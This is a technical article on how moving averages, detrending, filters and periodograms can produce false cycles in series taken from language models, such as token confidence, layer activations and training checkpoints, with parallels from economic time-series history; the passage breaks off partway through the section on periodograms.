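# Spurious oscillations and smoothing artifacts in analyses of model activations and rollouts

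## Series taken from language models, and how persistent they are

A spurious oscillation is a cycle that comes from the analysis, not the data. Averaging, removing a trend, estimating a spectrum and extracting principal components can each turn irregular numbers into smooth waves, most readily when the series is short and each value resembles the one before. Economists and climate scientists have dealt with this problem for decades. It now also affects language model research, because researchers record numbers at every token, layer or training step and look for patterns in them.

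A reasoning model working on a competition math problem may write a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) before it answers. Each token has a confidence score, which is high when nearly all the probability is on one candidate for the next token and low when it is spread across several. The raw scores fluctuate from token to token. DeepConf averages them over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average in each rollout (one complete output) to decide which rollouts to trust. With a 256-token window, the trace shows dips a few hundred tokens long, which a reader can easily take for a rhythm of doubt and recovery. This pattern could come from the model or from the averaging.

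Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined token confidence in 16 rollouts for each of 500 math problems, all from one small model. Most of the variance was in slow drifts, and it fell steadily from slow fluctuations to fast ones. Rollouts with correct answers had slightly more variance in fluctuations about 18 tokens long. That feature alone ranks a correct rollout above an incorrect one 64% of the time on one benchmark and 57% on the other, where chance is 50%. Eighteen tokens is roughly a short sentence or an equation step, so Mallappa suggests that correct rollouts may have a steadier rhythm, but calls this reading untested. Drifting noise without any cycle also has some variance at 18 tokens, so the reading needs a comparison with noise that drifts equally strongly.

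### Five orderings

A series is a list of values in a fixed order, and language models supply at least five orders.

Series with one value per token often run to thousands of values. Mallappa's rollouts averaged 3,761 tokens on the harder benchmark and 2,081 on the easier one. Series with one value per layer are far shorter, since Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Some models run the same block of layers repeatedly, which gives a series by loop, often of a few dozen values at most. Conversations and games between agents give series by turn, and ten rounds is a common length. Training gives series by step, and a loss curve can have hundreds of thousands of points, but analyses that need the saved weights have far fewer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) followed three models through seven checkpoints each.

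The length of a series limits which cycles it can show. The period of a cycle is the number of steps it takes to repeat, and its frequency is one divided by the period, in cycles per step. Ten rounds have room for one cycle of period 10 or two of period 5. If a wave fits into the data only once, it cannot be distinguished from a bend, because the data do not show it repeating.

### Noise with memory

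Autocorrelation measures how far a series resembles itself some number of steps earlier, a number called the lag. For a series $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k} (x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t+k} - \bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (x_t - \bar{x})^2}.$$

White noise is a series whose values are uncorrelated with one another, so its true autocorrelation is zero at every lag except 0. The simplest noise with memory is first-order persistent noise, or AR(1), in which each value is a fraction $\phi$ of the last plus fresh noise:

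$$x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Its autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\phi^k$. With $\phi = 0.8$ that gives 0.8 at lag 1, 0.33 at lag 5 and 0.11 at lag 10, so half of any disturbance is gone after about three steps. (With positive $\phi$ this process also goes by the name of red noise, since slow fluctuations dominate it as they do red light.)

At $\phi = 1$ the series is a random walk. Each value is the previous one plus new noise, so past disturbances never decay and the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the walk starts from zero, the correlation between an earlier step $s$ and a later step $t$ is $\sqrt{s/t}$, which is 0.98 for steps 31 and 32 and 0.18 for steps 1 and 32. A random walk is the natural first guess for anything that accumulates, as several of the five orderings do. Training adds an update to the existing weights, and a conversation keeps its earlier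 turns in the context that the model reads next.

White noise, AR(1) and the random walk contain no cycles, so they are useful as null models. A null model is a process without the claimed effect, which an analyst runs through the same steps as the real data to see what those steps produce when the effect is absent. White noise is usually too weak a null model for series from language models, because almost any drifting series will look unusual compared with it.

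### What a persistent series is worth

Neighboring values that resemble each other partly repeat the same information. The variance of the mean of $n$ independent values is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single value. For AR(1) the correlations between values add to it, and when $n$ is large the sum is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\phi + 2\phi^2 + \cdots\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

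A series of $n$ persistent values estimates the mean only as precisely as $n(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$ independent values would. For $n = 100$ and $\phi = 0.8$, this effective sample size is $100 \times 0.2/1.8$, or about 11, so the true standard error is three times what the textbook formula for independent data gives.

The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as series get shorter. At $\phi = 0.8$, summing the terms exactly gives 11.6 for the hundred values, 4.1 for a series of 32 layers and 1.8 for ten rounds. The formula also applies only to the mean. For the correlation between two unrelated AR(1) series with the same $\phi$, $\phi^2$ replaces $\phi$ in the fraction, so a hundred pairs count as about 22 independent pairs.

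Persistence also looks weaker than it is in short series. Subtracting a series' mean forces the average correlation between different positions to $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the data, which is −0.11 for ten values and −0.03 for 32. For a related reason, the usual estimate of $\phi$ is too low by about $(1+3\phi)/n$ on average. An analyst with 32 layers and a true $\phi$ of 0.8 will typically estimate something near 0.7, and a null model built on that estimate will drift less than the real series.

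### From token to token

An activation is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the product of two values in the autocorrelation becomes a dot product. Many analysts use its normalized form, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, computed such cosines for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile, a large corpus. They compared the activations at evenly spaced tokens with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary series, whose statistics do not change with position, the similarity depends only on the lag. For comparison, they built a stationary surrogate by using the average similarity for each lag at every position. The measured similarities varied noticeably with position, so an AR(1) null with a single $\phi$ misdescribes these activations even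 if it matches their average persistence.

They also measured how much of an activation's variance its context explains, by projecting the activation onto the space spanned by the preceding activations. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 vectors span up to 500 dimensions and would capture about 22% of the variance of a purely random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 12% in Llama's 4,096. Real activations are concentrated in fewer directions, which raises this baseline by an unknown amount, but 80% is well above both figures.

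Another weakness of a plain cosine is that any direction shared by all activations raises it at every lag. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, therefore subtract the mean activation at each position and scale the vectors to an average squared length of 1. They then define a layer's autocorrelation at lag $\tau$ as the average dot product between the resulting vector at a reference position and the one $\tau$ tokens earlier.

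The first measurements used artificial sentences whose hidden structure was known. A root symbol turns into two symbols, each of those turns into two more, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. These expansions form a tree, and the higher a hidden symbol is in the tree, the longer the stretch of the sentence it governs. A transformer with five blocks learned to predict the tokens almost as well as the grammar allows.

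The autocorrelation fell in steps, with drops after lags 1, 3 and 7. In layer 3 it shrank by a factor of 8.5 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8. The autocorrelation of an AR(1) process would shrink by the same factor at every lag.

The tree explains the steps in the autocorrelation, which is measured from token 31. The hidden symbol above tokens 17 to 24 becomes certain at token 24, where it accounts for 90% of the variance of the layer-3 activation. Its share falls to 79% one token later and to 2.6% by token 31. Positions 24 to 30 therefore share a component with position 31 that position 23 lacks, so the autocorrelation drops after lag 7. The symbols above tokens 25 to 28 and tokens 29 to 30 produce the two earlier drops in the same way. Together the three symbols account for 77–83% of the layer-3 autocorrelation at lags 4 to 7, but only 34–55% at lags 1 to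 3, where effects that no single symbol explains also contribute. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

Before training, the network's activations already had a positive autocorrelation. It was the same at all lags within a layer and ranged from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Untrained attention averages almost evenly over all earlier tokens, so the averages at any two positions include some of the same tokens. The autocorrelation was an artifact of this averaging alone, and training removed it.

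For real text, Cagnetta and Acevedo used five open models and two corpora. In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation died out within a few tokens. In the deepest, it settled on a flat tail across the whole context. This tail comes from an offset shared by all tokens in a sample, although it looks like extremely slow decay. It survived when they shuffled the tokens within each sample, so it cannot depend on token order, and it vanished when they subtracted each sample's own mean. After this subtraction, the total autocorrelation rose over the first half of the network and then roughly leveled off.

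They trace what remains to features that stay active over several tokens, which they identify with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits an activation into a few active features. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run of consecutive tokens on which a feature was active grew from 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 after shuffling. Deleting a single persistent feature lowered the autocorrelation during its run by 3–13%, depending on model and corpus, compared with less than 1% for a feature that was active but not persistent. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of persistence, because in the one case where they compared sizes (Gemma 2 9B), the persistent features also accounted for about four times as much of the activation's squared length.

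Token confidence, the series from the opening example, also has long memory. On logarithmic axes, its spectrum falls with a slope between −0.68 and −0.80. White noise has a slope of 0, and 1/f noise, whose correlations die away very slowly, has a slope of −1. Averaging over DeepConf's window of 2,048 tokens would shrink the standard deviation of white noise by a factor of 45 and that of AR(1) noise with $\phi = 0.8$ by a factor of 15, but a series close to 1/f noise would keep most of its drift.

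Mallappa tested this within single rollouts. Lengthening the stretch under study from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the smallest windowed average by 0.74 on the harder benchmark. When the same tokens were shuffled, the drop was 0.15. In artificial series with the same spectrum as the real data but otherwise random timing, the drop was 1.10, so persistence alone can produce a deep dip without any event in the reasoning.

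### From layer to layer

Neighboring layers are alike largely because of how a transformer works. A layer does not replace its input. It computes an update and adds it to a running vector, the residual stream:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m_l$ that of its feed-forward part. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found cosines between neighboring layers of Llama 3.1 70B that were very high throughout and often close to 1. They put this down to anisotropy, the crowding of activations into a narrow range of directions. Addition contributes too. The stream grows longer as updates pile up, and in the second half of the network each update is much smaller relative to it, apart from the last few layers.

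A high cosine similarity between the states before and after a layer's update is weak evidence that the layer is inactive. If the update is orthogonal to the stream and has $q$ times its length, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+q^2}$. An update a third as long as the stream therefore leaves a cosine of 0.95, even though all of it is new content. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95% in late layers and classes those layers as idle, which the cosine alone cannot establish. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) compared layers over 1,000 windows of 1,024 tokens and found that differences accumulated with depth even though adjacent states were highly similar.

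Nearby layers have similar states and distant layers have different ones, as in a random walk. A walk with independent updates of equal length would already have a cosine of about 0.95 between its tenth and eleventh states. But the models' updates are not independent. Patrawala and colleagues compared updates from different layers over about 100,000 tokens and found that adjacent updates partly cancel in five of seven model families (all but GPT-2 and Phi), with an average cosine near −0.2. Updates further apart were mostly at right angles or positively aligned.

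A cosine of −0.2 is nearly 13 standard deviations from zero for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 1/64. Patrawala and colleagues also drew pairs independently from the layers' real outputs, which have preferred directions, and against that null a typical case is only about 3 standard deviations out. The finding does not depend on either comparison, because the cancellation was missing early in training and appeared later, and when they altered the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed with it.

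When the series runs over layers, negative correlation between adjacent updates weakens the random walk but does not eliminate it. Suppose adjacent updates have a correlation of −0.2 and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The variance of the summed updates then grows by $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ of an update's variance per layer, instead of 1. After 32 layers, the path has spread about three quarters as far as an ordinary random walk, and each state is still mostly the same as the one before it.

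## How moving averages and detrending produce cycles from noise

Some of the persistence in activations and confidence scores arises inside the model. An analyst who smooths the recorded numbers adds more, and enough smoothing turns even white noise into waves. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky showed this in 1927 with numbers from a government lottery. (English sources also spell the name Slutzky.)

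In an experiment first published in 1927, Slutzky (1937), *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, took the last digit of each number drawn at random and replaced it with the sum of ten neighboring digits. When about 125 of these sums are plotted over an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, the two curves rise and fall in much the same way. Summing the sums, again ten at a time, gave 1,000 values with much smoother waves. After the smallest ripples were excluded, the standard deviation of the half-wave lengths was 48.6% of their mean, compared with 47.0% for 93 real business cycles in 12 countries.

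The British statistician G. Udny Yule reached a related result in the same year, in work on sunspot numbers. As Pollock (2014), in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, recounts, Yule fed white noise into an equation with two steps of memory and got cycles regular enough to suggest a mechanical origin. One such equation is

$$x_t = 1.56\,x_{t-1} - 0.81\,x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t.$$

In Yule's equation, a single disturbance oscillates with a period of 12 steps and shrinks by 10% per step, while continuing noise keeps the oscillation going. The name Slutsky–Yule effect covers both this result and the waves produced by summing noise. Yule's 12-step cycle is a property of the process, so an analyst is right to report it, but waves that appear because the analyst summed the data are artifacts of the analysis.

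Slutsky's lottery sums can be read in two ways, which *Chancing an interpretation* (Barnett, 2006) calls "real" and "statistical". In the real interpretation, random causes add up in nature, as in Slutsky's own example of a harvest that depends on many days of rain. In the statistical one, the economist's data processing adds them up. Both kinds of summing occur with language models. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's experiment, the untrained network's attention averaged over earlier tokens, so the summing took place during the forward pass. A moving average on a plot is applied after the forward pass, and its effects disappear when the analyst goes back to the raw values.

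### How long the waves are

Take white noise $x_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$ and average it over a window of $m$ steps:

$$y_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} x_{t-j}.$$

Each average has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Two averages $k$ steps apart share $m-k$ of their terms, which gives them a covariance of $(m-k)\sigma^2/m^2$. Dividing the second by the first gives the autocorrelation

$$\rho_k = 1 - \frac{k}{m} \quad \text{for } k \le m,$$

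and zero at longer lags. With a ten-step window, neighboring values have a correlation of 0.9 even though the original values had none.

The lag-1 autocorrelation is enough to calculate how often a Gaussian series crosses its mean. Write the next value as $y_{t+1} = \rho_1 y_t + \sqrt{1-\rho_1^2}\,z$, where $z$ is independent noise with the same variance as $y_t$. The pair $(y_t, z)$ is equally likely to point in any direction of the plane. The directions for which $y_t$ is below the mean and $y_{t+1}$ above it fill a wedge with angle $\arccos \rho_1$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. The mean spacing of upward crossings is therefore

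$$\frac{2\pi}{\arccos \rho_1}.$$

A series peaks where its step-to-step differences change from positive to negative, so the same formula gives the spacing between peaks if $\rho_1$ is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the differences.

| Series | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Steps between upward crossings | Lag-1 autocorrelation of differences | Steps between peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 3 |
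| One ten-step average | 0.9 | 13.9 | 0 | 4 |
| Two ten-step averages | 0.985 | 36.3 | 0.85 | 11.3 |

One pass of the moving average produces jagged swings of about 14 steps. A second pass smooths them, leaving ripples with peaks about 11 steps apart on top of longer waves. Someone who did not know how the series was made could easily report two rhythms.

These spacings are averages, and individual waves vary widely. But runs of similar waves are common enough to mislead. Slutzky subtracted five slow sine waves from 240 terms of the doubly summed series and found that a sixth, with a period of 40, matched the remainder for six cycles in a row. Eventually such a series stops matching one wave and follows another with a different length or timing.

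The sample autocorrelation of a smoothed series can also show false cycles, so plotting it is not an independent check. Slutzky computed it for 128 terms of another summed series, at lags from 11 to 64. The true autocorrelation was zero at nearly all of those lags, yet the estimates oscillated, and sine waves with periods of 9 and 6 fitted them well. A US Census Bureau paper, *The Perils of Inferring Serial Dependence from Sample Autocorrelations of Moving Average Series*, shows that this can happen with any finite moving average of noise. Estimates at neighboring lags come from the same short series, so their errors are correlated and form waves.

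### Which frequencies an average keeps

If the input to a moving average is a sine wave, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency with a different height. The ratio of the two heights is the filter's gain. For an $m$-step average, summing a geometric series gives

$$G(f) = \left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} e^{-2\pi i f j}\right| = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi m f)}{m \sin(\pi f)}\right|.$$

A ten-step moving average keeps 90% of the height of a cycle with a period of 40 steps and 64% at 20 steps. It completely removes a cycle with a period of 10 steps, because every window contains exactly one full cycle. At 6.7 steps it keeps 22% of the height, and a centered window puts peaks where the original has troughs.

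The gain is highest at frequency zero, so a moving average alone favors slow fluctuations but no particular period. A preferred period appears when a second operation, such as taking differences between neighboring values, removes the slowest fluctuations. Slutzky proved that as the numbers of two-step sums and differences applied to white noise grow in a fixed proportion, the result comes arbitrarily close to a sine wave over a stretch of any chosen length. The sine's period $L$ satisfies $\cos(2\pi/L) = \rho_1$, which is the same as the crossing formula.

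With $a$ sums and $d$ differences, the combined gain is proportional to $\cos^a(\pi f)\,\sin^d(\pi f)$ and peaks where $\tan^2(\pi f) = d/a$. One difference for every 40 sums puts the peak at a period of 20 steps, regardless of the original noise.

Averaging a series and then differencing it can mislead even a careful economist. Simon Kuznets reported "long swings" of about 20 years in economic growth after averaging each series over five years and then subtracting the value five years earlier from the value five years later. Together, these steps multiply the amplitude of a 20-year cycle by about 1.8 and remove a 10-year cycle entirely. In 1968, E. Philip Howrey identified the swings as a product of this processing. Pollock retells this history in *Spurious Cycles in Macroeconomic Data*. A researcher who smooths an entropy trace and then plots its changes applies the same two operations.

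### Exponential smoothing

Many plots of training loss use an exponential moving average instead of a window. Each smoothed value is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous smoothed value plus a fraction $1-\phi$ of the new observation:

$$s_t = \phi s_{t-1} + (1-\phi)x_t.$$

When $x_t$ is white noise, this is the equation for an AR(1) process, with the noise scaled down by $1-\phi$. At $\phi = 0.9$, the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.9 and upward crossings are 14 steps apart on average, the same as for a ten-step window. At $\phi = 0.99$, the crossings are 44 steps apart on average. An analyst who measures the persistence of the smoothed curve will therefore recover the smoothing parameter $\phi$.

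Training can contain this filter. Momentum, a common part of training algorithms, keeps an exponential average of recent gradients, and the weights accumulate those averages. A page from San José State University describes the temperature of a body the same way, as a running sum of exponentially weighted noise, and says that double smoothing gives the appearance of cycles. Slow waves in a weight's path through training can therefore come from random gradients, even if the analyst does no smoothing.

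### Smoothed scores that react late or early

A trailing window contains only the current value and earlier ones, so its average lags behind a rising series. If the series rises steadily, the average over the last $m$ values equals the value $(m-1)/2$ steps ago. The delay is 127.5 tokens for a 256-token window and 1,023.5 for DeepConf's 2,048-token window. For an exponential average, the delay is $\phi/(1-\phi)$, or 9 steps at $\phi = 0.9$ and 99 at $\phi = 0.99$.

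A trailing average delays changes in the scores of probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property such as "this answer is wrong" from a model's activations. Suppose a probe's raw score jumps from 0 to 1 at token 500. Its 64-token trailing average reaches 0.5 at token 531 and 0.9 at token 557. If the model writes a correction at token 520, the probe will appear to respond to it in the plot, although the raw score changed 20 tokens earlier.

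Centering the window removes the delay but makes the average rise too early. A centered 65-token average starts to rise at token 468, 32 tokens before the change at token 500, because its window already includes that token. Showing that an internal signal comes before a visible behavior therefore requires raw scores or a trailing window.

Smoothing two scores with trailing averages of different lengths also makes the one with the shorter window appear to lead. If both scores change at the same moment, a 64-token average of one appears to lead a 256-token average of the other by about 96 tokens.

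### Subtracting a straight line

Detrending a random walk also produces a spurious cycle, although detrending removes slow movement and smoothing keeps it. Nelson and Kang (1981) showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that subtracting a fitted straight line from a random walk leaves an apparent cycle that spans most of the sample. The spectrum of the remainder has a single peak at a period of 0.83 times the sample length. Pollock places the peak at 1.265 cycles per sample, or 0.79 of the length.

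Least squares guarantees part of this pattern. The residuals from a fitted line must sum to zero and have no correlation with time. If they changed sign only once, say from negative to positive, they would correlate positively with time. They must therefore change sign at least twice, going high, low and high again, or the reverse. Fitting a polynomial of degree $p$ forces at least $p+1$ sign changes, or at least four for a cubic. Because a random walk changes slowly, its residuals mostly form broad waves between these crossings.

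Nelson and Kang's result predicts an apparent period of about 27 layers for a series of 32 layers, and about eight rounds for a ten-round game. Patrawala and colleagues found that updates from adjacent layers partly cancel, but this would probably not reduce the artifact much, because Nelson and Kang's simulations suggest that correlation between a walk's steps has little effect on it.

A follow-up, *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, reports that a fitted line typically explains about 44% of the variance of a random walk with no trend, regardless of the walk's length. The residuals have only about 14% as much variation as the original series. This is close to the calculated value for a long walk of $n$ steps, each with variance 1, where the average squared distance is $n/2$ from the starting point and $n/15$ from the fitted line, or 13% as much. A good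 fit is therefore poor evidence for a trend. The follow-up also found spurious correlations between pairs of detrended random walks, so two probe scores that rise and fall together after detrending may be unrelated.

A simple check for a spurious cycle is to cut the series in half and repeat the analysis. A real cycle of 27 steps keeps its period, whereas a period produced by detrending shrinks with the sample. Half the series must be long enough to hold the claimed cycle, so the check can't be used on most series indexed by layer.

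Taking differences instead of subtracting a line works well for a random walk, because it recovers the white noise that was summed to make the walk. But if the series is white noise around a real straight line, differencing creates a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5 and a zigzag that crosses its mean upward every three steps on average. The right method depends on which kind of series it is, and statistical tests to distinguish them often give no clear answer, even with decades of economic data.

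Band-pass filters remove both slow and fast fluctuations. A common one in economics, by Marianne Baxter and Robert King, keeps cycles of 6 to 32 quarters. For a perfect filter with those limits, the crossing formula gives an upward crossing every 9.5 steps with white noise and every 14 with a random walk. Any irregular series will oscillate after such a filter, so an oscillation is a finding only if it has something that filtered noise lacks, such as a much narrower range of periods or a consistent link to events in the text.

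### The dispute over the Hodrick–Prescott filter

The longest argument over artifacts of this kind concerns a method that Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott introduced in 1980 for separating economic growth from business cycles. The Hodrick–Prescott filter chooses a trend $g_t$ that stays close to the data $y_t$ but bends as little as possible, by minimizing

$$\sum_t (y_t - g_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[(g_t - g_{t-1}) - (g_{t-1} - g_{t-2})\right]^2.$$

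The remainder, $y_t - g_t$, is the cycle. A larger $\lambda$ makes the trend stiffer, and the standard value for quarterly data is 1,600.

*Detrending, Stylized Facts and the Business Cycle* (Harvey and Jaeger, 1993) showed that detrending with the Hodrick-Prescott filter can lead investigators to report spurious cycles. *Effects of the Hodrick-Prescott filter on trend and difference stationary time series* (Cogley and Nason, 1995) found that the filter can generate business-cycle dynamics from data that have none. Both papers identified the random walk as an example. Cogley and Nason described the filter as differencing the data and then smoothing the differences, which is similar to Slutsky's method for producing a sine wave.

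The spurious period follows from the formula. Let $u = 2 - 2\cos(2\pi f)$. Away from the ends of the series, the gain of the remainder is $\lambda u^2/(1+\lambda u^2)$, and the power of a random walk at frequency $f$ is proportional to $1/u$. Squaring the gain and multiplying gives the power of the filtered walk:

$$\frac{\lambda^2 u^3}{(1+\lambda u^2)^2}.$$

This is largest when $\lambda u^2 = 3$, a period of about $2\pi(\lambda/3)^{1/4}$ steps. For $\lambda = 1{,}600$ the period is 30 quarters, or seven and a half years, which is a believable length for a business cycle. Guay and St-Amant (1996) report the same 30-quarter peak in *Do Mechanical Filters Provide a Good Approximation of Business Cycles?* With $\lambda = 100$ the period would be 15 steps, so a random walk over 32 layers would seem to have about two cycles.

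In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2016; journal version 2018), Hamilton tested the filter on US stock prices and consumer spending from 1950 to 2016. Quarterly changes in each series were almost impossible to predict from its own past. After filtering, past values of each series predicted both series very well. For a random walk, these patterns depend only on the smoothing parameter $\lambda$. When Hamilton estimated $\lambda$ from common economic series under the filter's own assumptions, he got values around 1 or lower, far below the 1,600 usually used for quarterly data.

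Pollock defends the filter and objects to the word "spurious". He argues that because the filter's gain never exceeds 1, it cannot amplify anything, and every fluctuation in its output was already in the data. It can make the fluctuations look more regular, though, by removing the slow movements that carried them away from zero. Pollock also rejects the random walk as a full model of the economy, because real economic output runs into limits that a random walk does not have.

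Guay and St-Amant point out that how the filter is judged also depends on what its output is compared with. The critics compared it with the differences of the series, and by that measure the filter multiplies the power of a random walk at 30 quarters by 13. But the output has only 56% of the power that the series itself has at that period, so the filter weakens fluctuations at business-cycle periods. Even so, the output has a peak at 30 quarters that the original spectrum lacks. Claiming a rhythm means claiming that the series has a preferred period, and a peak that only filtering produces is not evidence of that.

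The other reply, Hodrick's (2020) *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, compares the Hodrick–Prescott filter with Hamilton's alternative and the Baxter–King filter. It uses six kinds of simulated series that resemble US output from 1947 to 2019. Hamilton's method did better on the simple series, including the random walk. The other two filters did better on complex series with a slowly changing trend and a real cycle. The best method therefore depends on what the analyst already believes about the series. Economists can use growth theory to justify a smooth trend, but an analyst of token confidence usually has no comparable theory.

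Hamilton's alternative predicts each value from four consecutive values that are at least eight quarters old, and treats the prediction error as the cycle. For a random walk, the best prediction is the value eight quarters ago, so the error is the sum of the last eight steps. This moving sum of white noise has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 7/8 and crosses zero going upward about every 12 quarters on average. The method can therefore still produce cycles from noise (the Slutsky–Yule effect), even though it uses no future values.

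Phillips and Jin (2020) give another reason the filter produces spurious cycles. At common sample sizes, it doesn't fully remove a random trend, so part of the random walk remains in the supposed cycle. Results also depend on the choice of detrending method. In *Detrending and business cycle facts*, Canova (1998) applied a variety of methods to the same US data and got widely different "facts" about the business cycle.

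None of this proves that business cycles are artifacts. Harvey and Jaeger also fitted an explicit model of trend and cycle to US output, and Hodrick points out that the model's cycle closely resembled the filter's. This agreement is better evidence of a real cycle than the filtered curve alone, because the two methods make different assumptions.

### Ringing and the ends of short series

Filtering a single abrupt change can also produce waves. Suppose a series jumps from 0 to 1, and a filter removes every cycle shorter than 20 steps and keeps the longer ones unchanged. The output dips to about -0.09 before the jump, rises to about 1.09 after it, and ripples on both sides with a period of 20 steps. The filter's cutoff sets the period of these ripples, which are called ringing, so changing the cutoff changes their period.

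Ringing comes from negative weights in a filter. A moving average has only positive weights, so its response to a jump climbs steadily and never overshoots. However, its cutoff is gradual, which lets some fast fluctuations through. Filters with a sharper cutoff need negative weights, so they ring.

The Hodrick–Prescott filter rings only slightly when a series makes a permanent jump, but its trend starts rising before the jump and finishes afterward. With $\lambda = 1{,}600$, the remainder falls to about −0.5 just before the jump, rises abruptly to +0.5, and fades to zero about 14 steps later. The permanent change therefore looks like a slump followed by a temporary boom. Rollouts contain many abrupt changes, for example where a model stops reasoning and starts its answer, so a wave around such a point needs checking against the raw values.

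At the ends of a series, a filter's window extends past the data. Some software fills in the missing values with zeros, as NumPy's `convolve` does in its "same" mode. A centered nine-step average of a series that equals 1 everywhere then starts at 0.56, rises to 1 by the fifth value and falls again at the other end. On a plot by layer, this looks like a property that peaks in the middle of the network. Averaging only the available values at the ends avoids this artifact but leaves those points noisier.

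Filters that work through the Fourier transform have a different edge problem, because they treat the series as if it repeated forever. If the last value is far from the first, the repeated series jumps where the end meets the start, and a filter with a sharp cutoff produces oscillations, called ringing, at both ends.

The Hodrick–Prescott filter changes from two-sided to one-sided near the ends of a series. In Hamilton's stock-price example, the trend estimated from the full history stays almost flat through the 2000s, and the booms and crashes count as cycle. When the trend is estimated from only the data available at each date, it rises in expansions and falls in recessions. Guay and St-Amant cite Baxter and King's recommendation to discard three years at each end, which is 12 values per end for quarterly data. Discarding 12 layers at each end of a 32-layer model would leave 8.

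### What smoothing is good for, and how to test it

Smoothing helps when the signal is slower than the noise. A ten-step average shrinks the standard deviation of white noise by a factor of 3.2 and keeps 90% of the amplitude of a 40-step cycle, so the ratio of signal to noise nearly triples. For cycles shorter than about 13.5 steps, the average shrinks the signal by a larger factor than the noise. Smoothing helps less when the noise is persistent.

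Prediction is another legitimate use. DeepConf's windowed averages can help choose between rollouts even if their dips mean nothing, and the accuracy of the chosen answers shows whether the averages help. Statistical tests on smoothed values are riskier. Smoothing two unrelated white-noise series of 1,000 values with a ten-step window makes their correlation as uncertain as if there were only about 150 independent pairs. A test that assumes 1,000 independent pairs will give a significant result about 45% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

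Testing a processing pipeline on three artificial inputs shows most of what it does. One example is a pipeline that subtracts a 40-step trailing average from a 10-step one, a common way to highlight recent changes.

An impulse is a single 1 in a series of zeros. The example pipeline turns it into ten values of 0.075 followed by thirty of −0.025. If a pipeline consists only of weighted sums, its impulse response describes it completely, and the Fourier transform of that response gives the gain at every frequency. The example pipeline's gain has a broad peak at a period of about 55 steps, although no setting specifies that period.

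A step input is a series of zeros followed by ones. Filtering it shows delay, ringing and any movement before the event. In the example, the output climbs to 0.75 over ten steps, then declines to zero over the next thirty. A lasting rise or drop in confidence would therefore look temporary after filtering.

White noise can test steps that an impulse cannot, such as picking the largest peak or the lowest window. The analyst generates many noise series as long as the real one, runs each through the full analysis, from trimming to the final plot, and counts how often a cycle appears. A random walk of the same length is a harder test. Subtracting a fitted line from a 32-layer series fails this test because the residuals change sign at least twice in every run, which can look like a cycle.

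## Peaks in the spectrum of a short series

An analyst who suspects a cycle in a series will usually compute its spectrum, where a real cycle should appear as a narrow peak, but noise produces peaks too. In a short persistent series, the tallest peak tends to fall at a period about as long as the record, which is close to the period of the false cycle produced by detrending a random walk.

### How the periodogram works

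Arthur Schuster devised the periodogram in 1898 to search for hidden periods. It divides the variance of a series among a fixed set of frequencies. Take $n$ evenly spaced values and subtract their mean. For each whole number $j$ from 1 to $n/2$, multiply the series by a cosine that completes exactly $j$ cycles over the record, and add up the products. Do the same with a sine, then square the two sums and add them:

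$$I(f_j) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})\cos 2\pi f_j t\right)^2 + \left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})\sin 2\pi f_j t\right)^2\right], \quad f_j = \frac{j}{n}.$$

If the series contains a wave with $j$ cycles, its highs and lows line up with those of the cosine, the sine or both, and $I$ is large.

The spectrum of a 32-layer series has 16 frequencies, with periods of 32, 16, 10.7, 8, 6.4 and so on down to 2 layers. None of these periods is between 16 and 32 layers, so a 22-layer cycle doesn't match any of the frequencies.

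Each estimate is very noisy. For Gaussian white noise with variance $\sigma^2$, $I$ averages $\sigma^2$ at every frequency, but it is computed from two sums that are independent random numbers. The chance that $I$ exceeds $z$ times its average is then $e^{-z}$ (Vio and Andreani, 2018, *A critical comparison of the Lomb-Scargle and the classical periodograms*). Its standard deviation equals its average, and it is more than 3 times its average 5% of the time.

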